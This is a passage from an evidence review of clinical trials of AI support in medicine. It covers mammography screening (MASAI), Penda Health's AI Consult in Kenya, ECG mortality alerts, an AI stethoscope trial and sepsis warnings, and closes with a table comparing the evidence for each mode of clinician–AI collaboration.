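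Chance could account for some of the other 65. Some would probably otherwise have been found at the next screen or later, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others may be overdiagnoses. All 65 raise sensitivity. Nearly two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI arm had found only 262 cancers at screening and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76.2%.

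The European position paper argues that finding the extra cancers was a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which are more likely to be overdiagnosed. This is reassuring, though some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm.

The next screening round would be a better test of whether the extra cancers were found early or overdiagnosed. If AI had found cancers early, women in the AI arm should have fewer cancers at that round than women in the control arm. If the numbers were similar, more of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnoses. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, has called for studies of later rounds. These will be hard to interpret if both groups are having AI-supported screening by then, since many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it.

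### What MASAI leaves open about independent scoring

MASAI can't show whether clinicians and AI should answer separately, because the radiologists had the AI's marks as an aid and the trial has no record of what they would have decided without that aid. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists and the AI read independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* makes the same distinction between the trials.

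MASAI also cannot separate the effects of delegation and advice. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers, while single reading may have missed a few that a second reader would have caught. Knowing that a mammogram had scored 10 could also have made both readers more careful. A trial with four arms (neither feature, marks only, single reading only, or both) could separate these effects, but it would have to be much larger.

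Lång's team used one AI product with one type of mammography machine in one country, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A less experienced radiologist reading alone might rely more on the AI's marks. This approach, like adjudication, saves time only where a second reader would otherwise have read the mammogram.

In AI-STREAM, a Korean cohort study, radiologists in a programme with single reading used AI marks as advice. They found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. The study was not randomised and did not measure interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools AI-STREAM with MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD and gets a detection ratio of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but advises against using it because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.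 An average over different modes of using AI would not describe any service that a hospital could run.

### A tool that checks what the clinician has written

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. When a clinical officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis and moves to the next, GPT-4o reads everything she has entered so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. She can ignore a yellow signal. A red one opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge, though she can then leave her decision unchanged.

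A tool that answers first can pull the clinician towards its answer before she has formed her own. AI Consult checks each entry after she has written it, so it can't influence her initial answer for that entry, although an early alert may influence what she writes later in the visit. The initial entry also gives the clinic a record of what she would have done without the alert.

The arrangement partly resembles adjudication, since the software interrupts only when it finds a serious enough problem. But the AI has read the clinician's entries, which may anchor its assessment, and she settles the disagreement alone. The AI also has only the information she typed. Korom and colleagues reviewed three safety incidents in which the tool could not have helped, because the necessary detail never reached the record or the patient left before care was complete.

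Penda first tried running the check when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the plan, and they felt awkward taking it back. Clinicians used an earlier version, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits.

### The 2025 study of clinicians' errors

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the group with access, diagnostic errors were 16% less common (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%), and errors in taking the patient's history were 32% less common (22% to 41%).

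These results are for the period after Penda began promoting the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult (from 11% lower to 3% higher), and clinicians ended visits with red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed each one how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might get a benefit closer to the first month's.

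The graders saw only the notes, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician asked about a fever but didn't write down the answer, the grader might have counted an error the patient never experienced. History-taking, where this is most likely, also showed the largest improvement. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it, and several of the researchers work there or at Penda.

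Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Penda had these answers for fewer than 40% of visits. The published figures imply that graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, so most of those errors evidently made no difference to how patients felt a week later.

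Whether patients seek care elsewhere is a plausible outcome to measure, but it can mislead. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If a trial counted visits to other clinics as failures, it could reward unnecessary prescribing.

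### The randomised trial at Penda

The trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* ran from April to July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. It found no clear effect on treatment failure within 14 days.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower, probably because the two arms were unevenly split across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where more clinicians had the tool, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted analysis accounts for the clinic and estimates an average of 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer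 to 1 more.

The researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. That was a large effect to expect from a tool that clinicians could ignore, in clinics that already audited their care.

The expert panel rated diagnoses and treatment plans more favorably with AI Consult. In 2,000 visits, the odds that the panel agreed more strongly that the diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult (1.28 to 2.36), and the ratio for the treatment plan was 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34). But among the specific decisions that the researchers could count, correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and diagnoses of malnutrition in children did not differ significantly between the arms. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they don't rule out better care, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating the higher ratings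 as evidence of it.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial included no extra incentives to use the tool, so its results are closer to what the software does in ordinary use but may understate what it could do.

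Carry-over from an earlier rollout may have hidden part of any benefit. That rollout, to half of Penda's clinicians, ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began enrolling patients four days later with a new random assignment. Some clinicians in the control arm had therefore probably already used AI Consult for weeks. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among its users, which suggests that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. If those later assigned to the control arm kept these habits, the difference between the two arms would be smaller.

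The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both arms of the trial, so the extra 3 minutes seen with the tool in the 2025 study may not persist. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went into hospital. The reviewers linked none of these events to the tool, but the numbers are far too small to rule out a rare harm.

### Alerts from heart recordings

One trial of AI advice did report fewer deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), software used hospital patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs) to estimate their risk of dying, and warned the physician when a patient in the alert group was at high risk. Of 15,965 patients, 3.6% in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group died within 90 days (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, where the hazard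 ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90).

This is a loose form of advice-taking, because the physician had no answer of her own for the AI to correct. According to the trial registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Applying an artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiographic system for reducing mortality*, the physician received a message that the patient was at high risk of death, with a request to attend to the patient intensively but no recommendation of a particular treatment.

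Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, suggests in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that the message may have worked simply by drawing attention to sick patients. A Saudi trial of sepsis screening without AI gives his explanation some support. In that trial, 45 hospital wards with 60,000 patients introduced an alert at different times, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The alert went off when a patient had two of three simple warning signs. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days fell. A trial that compared the ECG software with a simple alert like this would show how much the AI's predictions add.

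The way physicians divided their time could also have exaggerated the effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, notes that the researchers randomised individual patients, who were under the care of 39 physicians. If those physicians spent more time with patients who triggered an alert, they may have had less for equally sick patients in the control group. Some of the difference in deaths would then come from worse care in the control group. Randomising physicians or wards would reduce this problem.

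A later hospital trial, which used AI to look for a low ejection fraction (a sign that the heart is pumping weakly), found no effect on deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports its secondary outcomes. Within 30 days, 4.3% of patients in the AI group and 4.5% in the control group died (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). About the same share of each group had an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that can confirm the problem (17.1% and 17.3%). Since the AI's advice did not lead to more scans, it had little chance of preventing deaths.

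Low use can have the same result. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 UK general practices to receive a stethoscope that uses AI to check for heart disease or to continue as usual. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was no higher in practices with the device (rate ratio 0.94, 0.86 to 1.02). Clinicians used it for 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so fewer than 2% of patients could have been examined with it.

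Patients examined with the stethoscope did have higher rates of diagnosis, but clinicians may have chosen it for patients they already suspected of having heart disease. Comparing whole practices avoids that bias, but the result then reflects both the device's effect and clinicians' reluctance to use it. Even a positive result would not have shown whether patients lived longer.

In the cardiovascular review, Ong and colleagues also pooled trials of AI that interprets heart images and found fewer major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, than with routine care (risk ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.96). They rated the certainty of the review's evidence as low or very low, so the result justifies better trials but not a change in practice.

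### Sepsis warnings

AI alerts should suit sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment can save lives. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured clinical results of using the alerts. In one of them, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of those given standard care. This is a difference in treatment, and it may or may not improve survival.

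A 2026 US trial used a language model to check physicians' care against SEP-1, a national standard for treating severe sepsis, and give them feedback soon afterwards. Like AI Consult, the model responded to what clinicians had already done. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but that intensive care admissions and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. With 301 patients, the trial had little chance of detecting a difference in deaths. To detect a fall from 15% to 12%, for example, it would have needed about 2,000 patients in each arm.

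The more impressive figures for sepsis come from studies without randomisation. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of an alert called TREWS, in which hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not. But the two groups of patients may have had different chances of survival anyway, for instance if clinicians were slower to act when symptoms were unusual. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes another hospital system where deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after nurses began receiving AI alerts. Other improvements in care over the same period could have contributed.

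### The evidence for each mode

None of these trials compared the effects of different collaboration modes on patients' health. In most, clinicians in the control group worked without AI, so the trial can show only whether its own arrangement did better than care without AI. The results also can't be ranked against each other, because the trials differed in their patients, software and outcomes. For example, the ratio of 0.83 is for deaths among hospital patients, while the ratio of 0.88 is for interval cancers among healthy women.

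The trials that came closest to comparing ways of sharing a decision did not follow patients to an outcome. The Everett trial compared giving clinicians the AI's advice before or after they made their own assessment, but it used written cases. ScreenTrustCAD compared different sets of readers before joint review, but it counted cancers found rather than cancers missed.

| Mode | Strongest outcome measured | Best evidence | What is missing |
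|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-taking | Deaths within 90 days | ECG alert trial: hazard ratio 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99). The Penda trial found no clear effect on treatment failure: odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | A comparison of the ECG alert with a simple alert; a primary care trial with more than 100,000 patients |
| Delegation combined with advice-taking | Interval cancers over two years | MASAI: ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18), within the 20% margin | Separate estimates for single reading and AI marks; cancers at the next screening round; deaths from breast cancer |
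| Co-authoring | Clinicians' time and burnout | The UCLA and Wisconsin trials of ambient scribes | A trial that follows patients' health; the share of serious draft errors that clinicians miss |
| Adjudication | Cancers found in live screening | ScreenTrustCAD: 4% more cancers with one radiologist and AI than with two radiologists (0% to 9%) | A randomised comparison of interval cancers; patient outcomes outside screening |
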